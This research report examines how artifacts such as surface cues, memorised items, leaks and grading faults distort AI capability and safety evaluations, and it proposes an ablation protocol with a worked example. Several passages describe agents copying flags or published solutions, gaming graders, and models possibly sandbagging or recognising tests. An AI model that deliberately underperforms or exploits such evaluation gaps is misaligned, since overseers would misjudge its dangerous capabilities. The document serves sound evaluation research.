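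Testers can't remove some shortcuts because they are in the model's memory. In one research task that Shao and colleagues examined, the agent had to find an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. It wrote out a published optimal network with 60 comparisons and got full marks, and its transcript showed no sign of any search. An engineer who needed a sorting network would sensibly do the same, but full marks for a known answer are no evidence that an AI system can make discoveries. To measure that, the tester needs a problem whose solution nobody has published.

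## What the cases share, where they differ, and which way artifacts mislead

The table puts one result from each kind of test side by side.

| Study | Test and model | Part withheld | Chance level | Score obtained | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srikanth and Rudinger | SNLI, RoBERTa | The premise | 33% | 70% | Surface cues left by the crowdworkers |
| Balepur, Desai and Rudinger | ARC school science, GPT-5 | The question | About 25% | 55.7% | Knowledge of science, often used to infer the question |
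| O'Brien and colleagues | WMDP-Bio, Llama 3.3 70B | The question | 25% | 54.7% | Knowledge of biology mixed with surface cues |
| Asadi and colleagues | MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | The microscope images | 20% | 43.8% | Knowledge of biology, helped by patterns in the questions |
| *CoRefine* | BixBench, small open models | The data | 25% | 38.5% | Unclear, perhaps informed guessing |
| Benkraouda and colleagues | picoCTF, Claude Opus 4.7 | The program and all tools | Zero | 7.4% | Memorised flags |
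| Zhu and colleagues | τ-bench airline tasks, null agent | All action | Zero | 38% | A grading fault |
| Liang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, best model | The project's code | Near zero | 76% (naming a file to change) | Familiarity with famous projects, plus memorised fixes |

The leak tends to be largest where the answer is easiest to reach without doing the task. In a multiple-choice test the answer is among the options, τ-bench's impossible tasks start with the database already in the right state, and SWE-bench's file paths have been public for years. A model can't get a competition flag this way unless it has memorized it, and the partial-input share on picoCTF was about 8%, compared with 57% for GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA and 64% for RoBERTa on SNLI.

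The cases also differ in what it takes to exploit the leak. On SNLI, a word-counting classifier could do it after training on about 550,000 pairs, while τ-bench requires no model. The exam and biology tests mostly require a model that already knows a lot, so their leaks can grow as models improve. For example, GPT-5.6 answered many of the judges' questions that Claude Haiku had failed to answer from the options alone.

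### Telling the explanations apart

A model can score well on partial input because it picks up on surface cues, knows the subject, or has memorised the items, or because the test has a leak or a grading fault. More than one of these can apply to the same test, so testers need more evidence to tell them apart.

If surface cues are responsible, a rule that uses no knowledge of the subject should do nearly as well as the model. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Compared with Llama 3.3's score from the options alone, that is

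(46 − 25) / (54.67 − 25) ≈ 71%

of the margin above chance. This doesn't prove that Llama 3.3 was choosing long options, because a model that knew the biology would often choose the same ones. The tester would have to make the options equally long without changing their meaning and see whether the score fell.

A model that usually gives the same answer can also look skilled. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model outscored two models that were given the X-rays, by 4.6 and 10.1 points. But the text-only model answered yes to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present. Averaging accuracy on yes items with accuracy on no items would expose this habit, because always answering yes would then score 50%.

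Surface cues occur in agent tasks too. Shao and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to work out which variables in a dataset caused which others. The program that generated the data happened to list causes before their effects. When a method considered only earlier variables as possible causes, its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639. Shuffling the variables would remove the cue without making the task harder for a method that doesn't rely on their order.

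A model that uses its knowledge of biology to choose between options should do about as well when the tester rewords the options or writes new items. A similar model that knows less biology, such as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model, should do worse.

A model that has memorised items should lose its advantage on new items of equal difficulty. It may also supply details the tester never showed it, such as an exact flag or part of a software repair. Finding the items online is much weaker evidence of memorisation. *BenchMarker* compared ten models' accuracy on items it had found online with their accuracy on the rest. The online items had the higher average on only four of the 12 tests. One of the four was MMLU, where the models averaged 85% on the online items and 75% on the others, a gap that could suggest memorisation.

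A leak usually leaves evidence in the log of the run. Lee and colleagues gave one of their capture-the-flag agents a web search tool, and its success rate on old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. According to the logs, the agent copied a flag in 63 cases and followed a published solution in eight. In one run, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag. An agent that remembers a flag can submit it without running such commands, even after the tester blocks the internet.

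However, access to an answer does not show that the score is wrong. Shao and colleagues require evidence that the test exposed a shortcut, that the shortcut affected the result, and that the grader gave credit for it. A case where an agent opens a hidden file but ignores it does not meet this standard. A null agent can expose a grading fault without this evidence. In one case they examined, an empty submission received full credit.

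### What artifacts do to decisions

*Triggering safeguards.* Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 70% on a four-option test with 100 questions. Its model knows 50 answers and guesses the rest, so it should score 50 + 50/4 = 62.5%. If clues give away 15 of the answers it doesn't know, it scores

50 + 15 + 35/4 ≈ 74%

and triggers the safeguards too early.

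A false alarm is usually the more tolerable mistake. SecureBio argues that wrongly ruling out a biological risk is far worse than raising a false alarm. False alarms still do harm, for example by causing refusals of legitimate requests and reducing trust in the next alarm. The error is also smaller if the company based its threshold on experts' scores on the same test and the experts could use the same clues.

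A single inflated test may not decide how a model's capabilities are judged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. Anthropic based this judgment on a set of evaluations and on weaknesses it had already considered disqualifying in an earlier model.

*Ruling out a capability.* Suppose the company treats a score below 40% on the same test as evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, and its model scores 35%. Without clues, the model would have known about 13 answers and guessed about 22 more correctly. If clues gave away eight of the answers it didn't know, it knew only about five. The company's conclusion is safer than it looks, because the model knows less than its score suggests.

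There are two exceptions. First, some faults lower scores. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which graders' assumptions about answer formats led them to underestimate performance by 5.3%. Second, clues can make a new model look like less of an advance than it is, which matters when the claim is that the model adds little to what is already available. Reflection, for example, judged Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline." Clues help most with questions a model can't otherwise answer, so they may help the weaker comparison model more. If they raise an older model's score from 55% to 67% and a new one's from 70% to 72%, the gap shrinks from 15 points to five. Reflection also used evidence from agent tasks, refusals and human uplift, which clues in answer options would not distort.

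*Claiming that knowledge is gone.* Suppose that clues give away 20 of the 100 answers. A model knows 30 of the other 80 and guesses the rest, so it scores 20 + 30 + 50/4 = 62.5%, or 37.5 points above chance. Two very different training methods could now mislead the tester:

- One removes all the model's knowledge but leaves its ability to use clues. The score falls to 20 + 80/4 = 40%, so 40% of the margin above chance remains even though the knowledge is gone.
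- The other removes no knowledge of the 30 answers but stops the model using clues. The score falls to 30 + 70/4 = 47.5%, so 40% of the margin disappears although the model has forgotten nothing.

On WMDP-Bio, the measured effect of filtering depended on the test. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance on the robust multiple-choice items. It kept none of the margin on the cloze version, where models never saw the options together. There the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strongly filtered one 24.4%. Clues and the cloze version's greater difficulty may both explain part of the difference between the tests.

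*Comparing models.* Suppose an older model and a newer one both know the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions. The older one ignores the clues, guesses the rest, and scores 40 + 60/4 = 55% on average. The newer one uses clues to find 20 more answers, guesses the rest, and scores 40 + 20 + 40/4 = 70%. The newer model scores 15 points higher even though it knows no more than the older one. A third model that knew 50 answers and ignored the clues would score 62.5%, ranking below the newer model despite knowing more.

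Real rankings do not always change this way. In *BenchMarker*, removing items with shortcuts preserved the ranking, but removing items with at least two writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points before Asadi and colleagues applied their B-Clean filter and trailed by one point after. The new order could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the disappearance of an eight-point lead over 428 questions.

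Grading faults can also change how agents rank. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions on SWE-bench Verified were wrong because the benchmark's tests accepted faulty repairs.

### Are the tests already too easy?

Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported that frontier models' hacking skills were becoming too strong for the benchmarks to measure. If a model gets almost everything right, a few leaked answers hardly matter.

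For knowledge tests, this objection is largely correct. A model that scores 95% on WMDP-Bio answers about 1,209 of its 1,273 items correctly. Even if it used clues to get all 405 shortcut items right, it must have answered about 804 of the other 868 correctly, or 93%. Those 868 items may also contain some clues, but a choices-only baseline probably wouldn't change anyone's view of what such a model knows.

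But many models that matter are not near the ceiling. In Reflection's November 2026 report, Beam and the models it was compared with scored 58.6% to 78.2% on WMDP's chemistry questions. After unlearning, models are supposed to score near chance, where a few leaked answers make a large difference.

Scores near the ceiling can also affect decisions. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training could run a simulated influence campaign. The model scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, on a test that Anthropic said appeared saturated. In agent tasks, a perfect score may be an artifact. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on the software benchmark SWE-Lancer without completing any of its tasks.

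### Have agent tasks and uplift trials replaced multiple choice?

Developers are adding new kinds of tests but still use the older formats. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one new test in which an agent carries out a simulated laboratory workflow and another in which it develops new methods in computational biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) uses older formats, including open-ended ProtocolQA, biorisk knowledge questions and a virology test in which the model selects several answers.

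Some of the new tests also suit a partial-input baseline. In Bio-Probe, which Turner also describes, the model reads a hypothesis and some experimental context, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have memorised them from papers. It might still do well by knowing which kinds of hypotheses usually turn out to be right. Testing it on the hypotheses alone would show how well it can do this way, although 21 results are too few for a precise estimate.

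Agent tasks have plenty of artifacts, but withholding input often fails to reveal them. Shao and colleagues examined 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems, and judged that 67% had benefited from a shortcut. Most of these agents had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. Deleting part of the problem might have hidden this shortcut by stopping them from finding the paper. The objection is therefore right that the original method is less useful for agent tasks, and testers have to adapt it.

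Uplift trials have a similar comparison built in, because the control group works without AI. But SecureBio expects researchers might repeat these trials only once a year, not for every new model, and suggests using cheaper tests to estimate what the next model would do. Artifacts in the cheaper tests would then matter more, since a model that improved only at exploiting those artifacts would appear to help people more.

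### Are low scores the bigger problem?

When the claim is that a model is safe, other sources of error are probably larger than artifacts. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities of one type in a cybersecurity test. When other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Few of the artifacts in this report could account for a difference that large. A model might also fail on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

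Correcting for refusals does not remove other errors from a score. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) scores models on WMDP by which of the letters A to D they give the highest probability, so a model that would have refused still gets a score. But a model that guesses the right answer from its length still gets full credit, and a model that deliberately favours a wrong letter still gets the question wrong.

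Artifacts can also hide underperformance. A model that conceals its knowledge but still picks the longest option might score 45%, which could look like a mediocre model's best effort. A partial-input baseline would give the tester some reason for suspicion if the model scored 50% from the options alone but 35% with the questions included. Refusals or a confusing prompt could cause this drop, and so could deliberate failure on questions the model recognised as dangerous. The comparison would miss a model that failed deliberately in both conditions, so it cannot replace serious efforts to get a model's best performance.

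## What a standard ablation protocol would require

Developers, governments and outside testers already have several guides to running and reporting capability evaluations. A partial-input score would fit into most of them, but it is hard to find one that explicitly includes it.

### What existing standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. It lists 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose in a system card, the document that describes a new model's safety tests. The criterion closest to a partial-input baseline concerns ablations. The developer should report results under "major, safety-relevant variations" on the normal test conditions, such as weaker safeguards or different tools, or state that it tried none. A developer that tried none still gets full credit if it explains why.

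McCaslin and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests "may contain learnable artifacts", which is one reason they want developers to state each test's format. Readers who know the format can tell that artifacts are possible, but not whether the test has any. McCaslin and colleagues also ask for a sample item from each test. A sample helps readers judge how hard the test is, but a single item can't show that, for example, the longest option is correct too often.

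The European Union has a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI. Developers who sign its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), promise that their evaluations will have internal validity, meaning that the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of methodological flaws. They can show this by, for example, using large enough samples, mitigating spurious correlations and rerunning a test with individual parts varied. A clue in the answer options is a spurious correlation, so a partial-input baseline would be good evidence of internal validity. But the chapter lists these methods only as examples, and neither its definition of internal validity nor its appendix on model evaluations mentions partial inputs.

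Benchmark scores also affect which models need independent external evaluation under the Code. A developer can skip it if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Suppose the reference model scores 70% with the help of clues, and the new model knows more but ignores the clues and scores 68%. The new model would meet this condition despite being more capable. The Code's other conditions, which cover known differences in capability, might still prevent the exemption.

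The Code is based on the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art." *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that this requirement makes evaluation a legal duty but leaves developers to decide what it involves.

American guidance is voluntary too. In January 2026, CAISI invited comments on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, outlines the guide's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The outline does not mention partial inputs.

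*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a later guide that builds on the draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU. For choosing a benchmark, the guide recommends checking what the test measures, inspecting items by hand where possible, making sure there are enough items, and considering contamination. This advice does not include running the test with part of the input missing, which can reveal patterns that inspection by hand would miss. For agent tests, the guide refers readers to other work, including Zhu and colleagues' checklist.

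*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to assess three detailed reports from spring 2025. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the criteria were not met by any of the three reports, including those on sample questions and on what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues mention no partial-input scores, but they were not looking for them, and three reports from 2025 are weak evidence of current practice.

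A choices-only score would have helped interpret one example from Reed and colleagues. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio required the models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. Alternatively, both models may have used the same clues in the options, which a choices-only run would have tested.

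### A proposed procedure

The eight steps below are a proposal drawn from problems in the cases above. No standards body has adopted them.

1. State which parts of each item the capability needs. A part is necessary if an expert could not do the task without it. This stops a tester from removing something dispensable, such as the answer options. If a task gives partial credit, the tester should also state which points an agent should lose with each part.

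2. Withhold each necessary part in turn, then in combination. A single run can miss a clue in the part it removes. For agent tasks, add one null agent that submits nothing and another that submits an empty file in the right format, because a grader may reject the first and reward the second.

3. Run the model under evaluation with the same reasoning effort, tools and number of attempts as in the ordinary test. Also run a model whose training ended before the test existed, which cannot have memorised the items. If there are thousands of items, train a small model on the reduced items too, because prompted models often miss patterns peculiar to one test. With a few hundred items, simple rules such as "choose the longest option" are a more realistic substitute.

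4. Use two prompts, one that says part of the item is missing and asks for a best guess, and one that does not mention the gap. Depending on the test, either wording can make a leak look smaller than it is.

5. Record the full-input and partial-input results for each item. Two averages cannot show whether the model got the same items right both times.

6. Sort the items that the model gets right on partial input by the likeliest explanation: surface cues, knowledge of the subject, memorised items, or a leak or grading fault. These call for different repairs. For agent tasks, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends giving reviewers the intended solution, which made CAISI's own review of transcripts more reliable.

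7. Report the full-input score, the partial-input score and chance, with intervals for the two scores and the numbers of items, runs and refusals. The partial-input share alone can hide a very noisy result.

8. Before the first run, write down which results will lead to keeping the test, repairing it, relabelling it as a test of something narrower or different, or withdrawing it. Otherwise, a developer could look at the results and then choose whichever treatment gives the more convenient score. McCaslin and colleagues recommend registering such interpretations in advance, either publicly or with a credible outside party.

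The number of attempts in step 3 also changes the chance level. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes the use of "pass@5" results, which count a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds. On a four-option question, five independent guesses would include the right answer

1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 76%

of the time. A partial-input score of 76% would then be no sign of a leak.

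### How many items the check needs

For a score p on n independent items, the usual 95% interval extends about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

on either side. At a score of 25%, this is 2.9 percentage points for 868 items, the size of WMDP-Bio Robust. For 107 items, the number of text-only virology questions Reflection used, it is 8.2 points.

Small tests can therefore miss moderate leaks. Suppose a model's true choices-only score on a four-option test is 30%. The result would be significantly above chance about 90% of the time with 868 items, but only about a quarter of the time with 107. Finding "no significant leak" with 107 items is thus weak evidence that there is no leak, and the tester should report the confidence interval instead.

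These figures assume that each item provides separate information. Items that share a protocol or dataset often succeed or fail together. If there are m items in each group and their results have a correlation of r, the effective number of items is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For 200 questions in groups of four with a within-group correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 200/1.9, or about 105. The interval is almost as wide as for the 107 virology questions.

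When there are no successes at all, the formula above gives an interval of zero width, which is plainly wrong. A better method is to ask how high the true success rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no successes. For 40 tasks,

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 7%

An agent that never finds the flag in 40 capture-the-flag tasks with the target removed might still find it in about 7% of similar tasks. But if a null agent always submits the same thing and the grader always gives the same verdict, its result on those 40 tasks is exact, and the 7% applies only to other tasks written in the same way.

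Two different questions need two different tests. To find out whether a partial-input score beats chance, the tester compares the number of correct answers with what guessing would produce. To find out whether the missing part made a difference, the tester uses the paired results from step 5. McNemar's test, which *BenchMarker* used to compare its judges with trivial rules, ignores the items where both runs gave the same result. If b items were right only with the full input and c were right only with part of it, the statistic is

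(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With fewer than about 25 such items, an exact version of the test is safer. A significant result shows that the model did better with the full input than with the partial one, but the model may still answer many items correctly from the partial input alone.

Running many versions also produces false alarms. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, one would be significant on average even if nothing leaked. Taking the higher of two scores has a similar effect. If two prompts gave independent results on 200 four-option items with no leak, the higher score would average about 1.7 percentage points above chance. A tester who plans to use the higher score should therefore set a stricter threshold, for example by testing each prompt at the 2.5% level.

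The simple formulas are enough for a first check. For organisations that test many models on the same items, NIST's AI 800-3 (2026) describes a more elaborate statistical approach that often gives more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. NIST demonstrates it on results from 22 models and three benchmarks.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company has a test of 200 multiple-choice items. Each item has a laboratory protocol with a deliberate error, a question that describes the failed result, and four possible explanations. The company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 70%, because such a model might help a novice find mistakes in a dangerous protocol.

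The tester first decides which parts of a test item an expert would need to answer it. An expert who could see the protocol and the options might answer correctly without the question, because the error is in the protocol. But nobody could find an error in a protocol they had not seen. The tester therefore plans one run without the protocol and another without either the protocol or the question.

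The company agrees to these rules before testing starts:

| Result when the protocol is missing | Action |
|---|---|
| The whole 95% interval is below 35%, ten points above chance | Keep the test |
| Higher, mostly because of clues, leaks or memorised items | Repair those items and rerun |
| Higher, mostly because of subject knowledge | Relabel the test and repair any faulty items |
| Still higher after repair, mostly because of clues, leaks or memorised items | Withdraw the test from safety decisions |

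The safeguards will apply if the full-input score is at least 70% or its uncertainty interval includes 70%. Finding a leak will not cancel them. Both rules reduce the risk of wrongly treating a model as safe.

The tester gets these results:

| Model and input | Correct out of 200 | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, everything | 150 | 75% | 69–81% |
| New model, no protocol, asked to guess | 104 | 52% | 45–59% |
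| New model, no protocol, gap not mentioned | 96 | 48% | 41–55% |
| New model, options only, better of two prompts | 56 | 28% | 22–34% |
| Older model, no protocol, asked to guess | 90 | 45% | 38–52% |

The question and options together provide much more information about the answer than the options alone. Always choosing the longest option gets 54 right, or 27%. The older model predates the test and still scores 45%, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation.

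The paired results compare the new model's run on everything with its run without the protocol when asked to guess:

| | Right without the protocol | Wrong without the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the protocol | 92 | 58 |
| Wrong with the protocol | 12 | 38 |

McNemar's statistic is (58 − 12)² / (58 + 12), or about 30, so the protocol clearly helped. It added 23 points, with an interval of about 15 to 31. The partial-input share is (52 − 25) / (75 − 25), or 54%, with an interval of roughly 41% to 67%. The tester calculates the share's interval from the paired results because the same items contribute to both scores.

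If the model guessed at random on every question it could not answer, about 32 of its 104 successes were lucky guesses and about 72 were not. To identify the lucky guesses, the tester asks each question four times without the protocol, moving the options so that the correct one appears once in each position. The model gets all four right on 70 of the 200 items, whereas random guessing would do so on fewer than one, on average.

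Two virologists then sort the 70 items:

- On 41, general laboratory knowledge is enough to identify the likely mistake.
- On 17, the question gives away the error, for example by mentioning the wrong temperature.
- On eight, only one option fits the wording of the question.
- On four, the original protocol is well known and the model can recite it.

Most of these successes come from knowledge, so under the rules the company must relabel the test as one of laboratory troubleshooting knowledge and stop citing it as evidence that a model can find errors in an unfamiliar protocol. The company also rewrites the 25 items with giveaway questions or options and replaces the four famous protocols.

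On the revised test, the model gets 142 items right with the full input (71%) and 84 without the protocol (42%). The 42% would have been a problem under the old label, but it matters less under the new one because an expert could often guess a common mistake without seeing the protocol.

The safeguards apply throughout. Both the original and revised scores are above the threshold, although the revised score's interval runs from about 65% to 77%. The relabelling isn't reassuring either, because a model that can often diagnose a failed experiment without seeing the protocol may be quite useful to a novice.

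### Deleting items or reporting them separately

The company could have deleted the 70 items that the model consistently answered without the protocol, instead of repairing the test. Suppose the model got 66 of them right when given the full input. It would then have got 84 of the other 130 right, or about 65%. The headline score would have fallen below the 70% threshold, mainly because the company had deleted questions about things the model knew.

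Reporting the two groups separately avoids this. Readers would see that the model scored 94% on the items it could answer without the protocol and 65% on the rest, along with the reasons for the successes. Both scores matter to readers worried about novices getting general laboratory advice, but the second matters more to those worried about models finding errors in new protocols.

Deletion also makes a test look cleaner than it is. Suppose the company deleted all 104 items that the model got right without the protocol. The model's score without the protocol on the remaining 96 would be zero, because the company kept only the items it got wrong. If the tester shuffled the options and ran the model again, the model would get about 24 right by luck. A low score after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the test is clean unless it comes from a new run, preferably with a different model.

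The same filter would lower the full-input score from 75% to 58/96, or 60%, although the model had not changed. Comparing the new model with others on the remaining items would also be biased against the new model, because the filter would have removed that model's successes and not theirs.

In 2018, the language researcher Rowan Zellers and colleagues used a method called *adversarial filtering* to build SWAG, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations. They selected wrong answers that fooled a group of classifiers, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT, a much stronger model, later solved the test easily when it saw the full input.

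Feng and colleagues see this as a warning that such a filter may make a test just hard enough for the models used in the filtering. BERT's success does not prove that it used artifacts, since it was also better at language. HellaSwag offers more direct evidence. Zellers and colleagues filtered it against stronger models in 2019, but LLaMA-2 70B could later answer many of its items without seeing the passages. The filter had removed clues that the 2019 models could use, but left some that a later model could use.

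Agent tests raise the same choice when a run includes cheating. CAISI suggests discarding such runs if they are rare and automatically failing them if they are common. These treatments can give quite different scores. Suppose an agent passes 30 of 40 tasks and cheats on six of those:

| Treatment of the six cheated runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 30/40 = 75% |
| Discard them | 24/34 ≈ 71% |
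| Count them as failures | 24/40 = 60% |

As with time horizons, the tester should publish the counts and rerun the six tasks with the shortcut blocked.

Some items should still be deleted, such as questions with a wrong answer key. A task whose flag the model has memorised should also be dropped when testing that model, unless the tester can change the flag. The tester should report how many items were removed and why, and give the score with and without them. The tester should also rerun the whole procedure after changing a test, because repairs can introduce new errors. For example, the wrong options that a language model added to MMLU-Pro were sometimes correct.

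### Cost, refusals, secrecy and access

In the worked example, the model runs cost $260, assuming ten cents a reply. Testing two models with the full input, without the protocol, and with the options alone takes 2,000 replies, using two prompts for each reduced version. Repeated runs with reordered options add 600. Having two virologists each spend 15 minutes on each of the 70 items takes 35 hours, which costs $7,000 at $200 an hour, the rate in one of McCaslin and colleagues' sample texts. The total is still far less than the cost of developing a new benchmark.

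Each run of a long agent task can be expensive. Testers can run null agents on every task for almost nothing and try the more expensive ablations on a sample. They should choose the sample at random, because picking tasks that look suspicious would exaggerate the estimated leak across the whole test.

Much of this work needs to be done only once. Benchmark developers know best what each item requires, so they could publish the reduced versions and the first baseline scores with the benchmark. CAISI already recommends that they specify the tools and rules for each benchmark. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned only by reading other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without. Evaluators would still need to repeat the baseline for stronger models.

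*Refusals.* A model may refuse a complete question about a pathogen but answer when it sees only the options, or the other way round. Suppose it answers all 200 four-option questions in the ordinary test but refuses 40 when the protocol is missing, and gets 80 of the other 160 right. Its partial-input score is 40% if refusals count as wrong, 50% if they are excluded, and 45% if the tester replaces each with a random guess. The choice of method could hide or exaggerate a leak, so testers should report the number of refusals and compare the two conditions on the questions the model answered both times.

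Testing a version of the model without safety training would avoid many refusals. Under the EU Code of Practice, evaluation teams should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The tester should use the same version for the full and partial runs, because removing safeguards can change what the model is able to do as well as how often it refuses. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without.

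Some of the most important questions are too dangerous to publish, but a developer can still report their partial-input scores, such as a model scoring 28% from the options alone. Readers cannot check the sorting in step 6 without seeing the items. For this, a developer could use STREAM's arrangement, which lets it leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, that then vouches for them in the system card.

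Testers should also be careful about publishing the clues. If developers learn that the longest option is usually right, the next model may learn it too. A small model trained on hazardous items may memorise some of them, so it needs the same protection as the items.

Government bodies could hold the test questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle images and text. Such a programme could test models with and without the images and publish both scores while keeping the questions private.

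*Access.* An outside evaluator who can run the ordinary test can usually run the partial-input version, since only the input changes. To help sort the successes, the evaluator also needs to know when the model's training data ends and to see its reasoning. Under the EU Code, developers should give evaluators adequate access, including to the model's reasoning where appropriate, and at least 20 business days counts as enough time for most evaluations. Developers also promise not to store or analyse an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission. This matters for private test items because each run sends them through the developer's system.

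Outsiders can do much less with a developer's private test, because only someone who has the questions can run them with a part missing. Reed and colleagues describe one such test, a set of 33 questions about biological weapons that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. On a four-option test of that length, a score of 25% would have a confidence interval of about plus or minus 15 points, so the developer or a trusted third party would need to examine the individual items as well as report the score.
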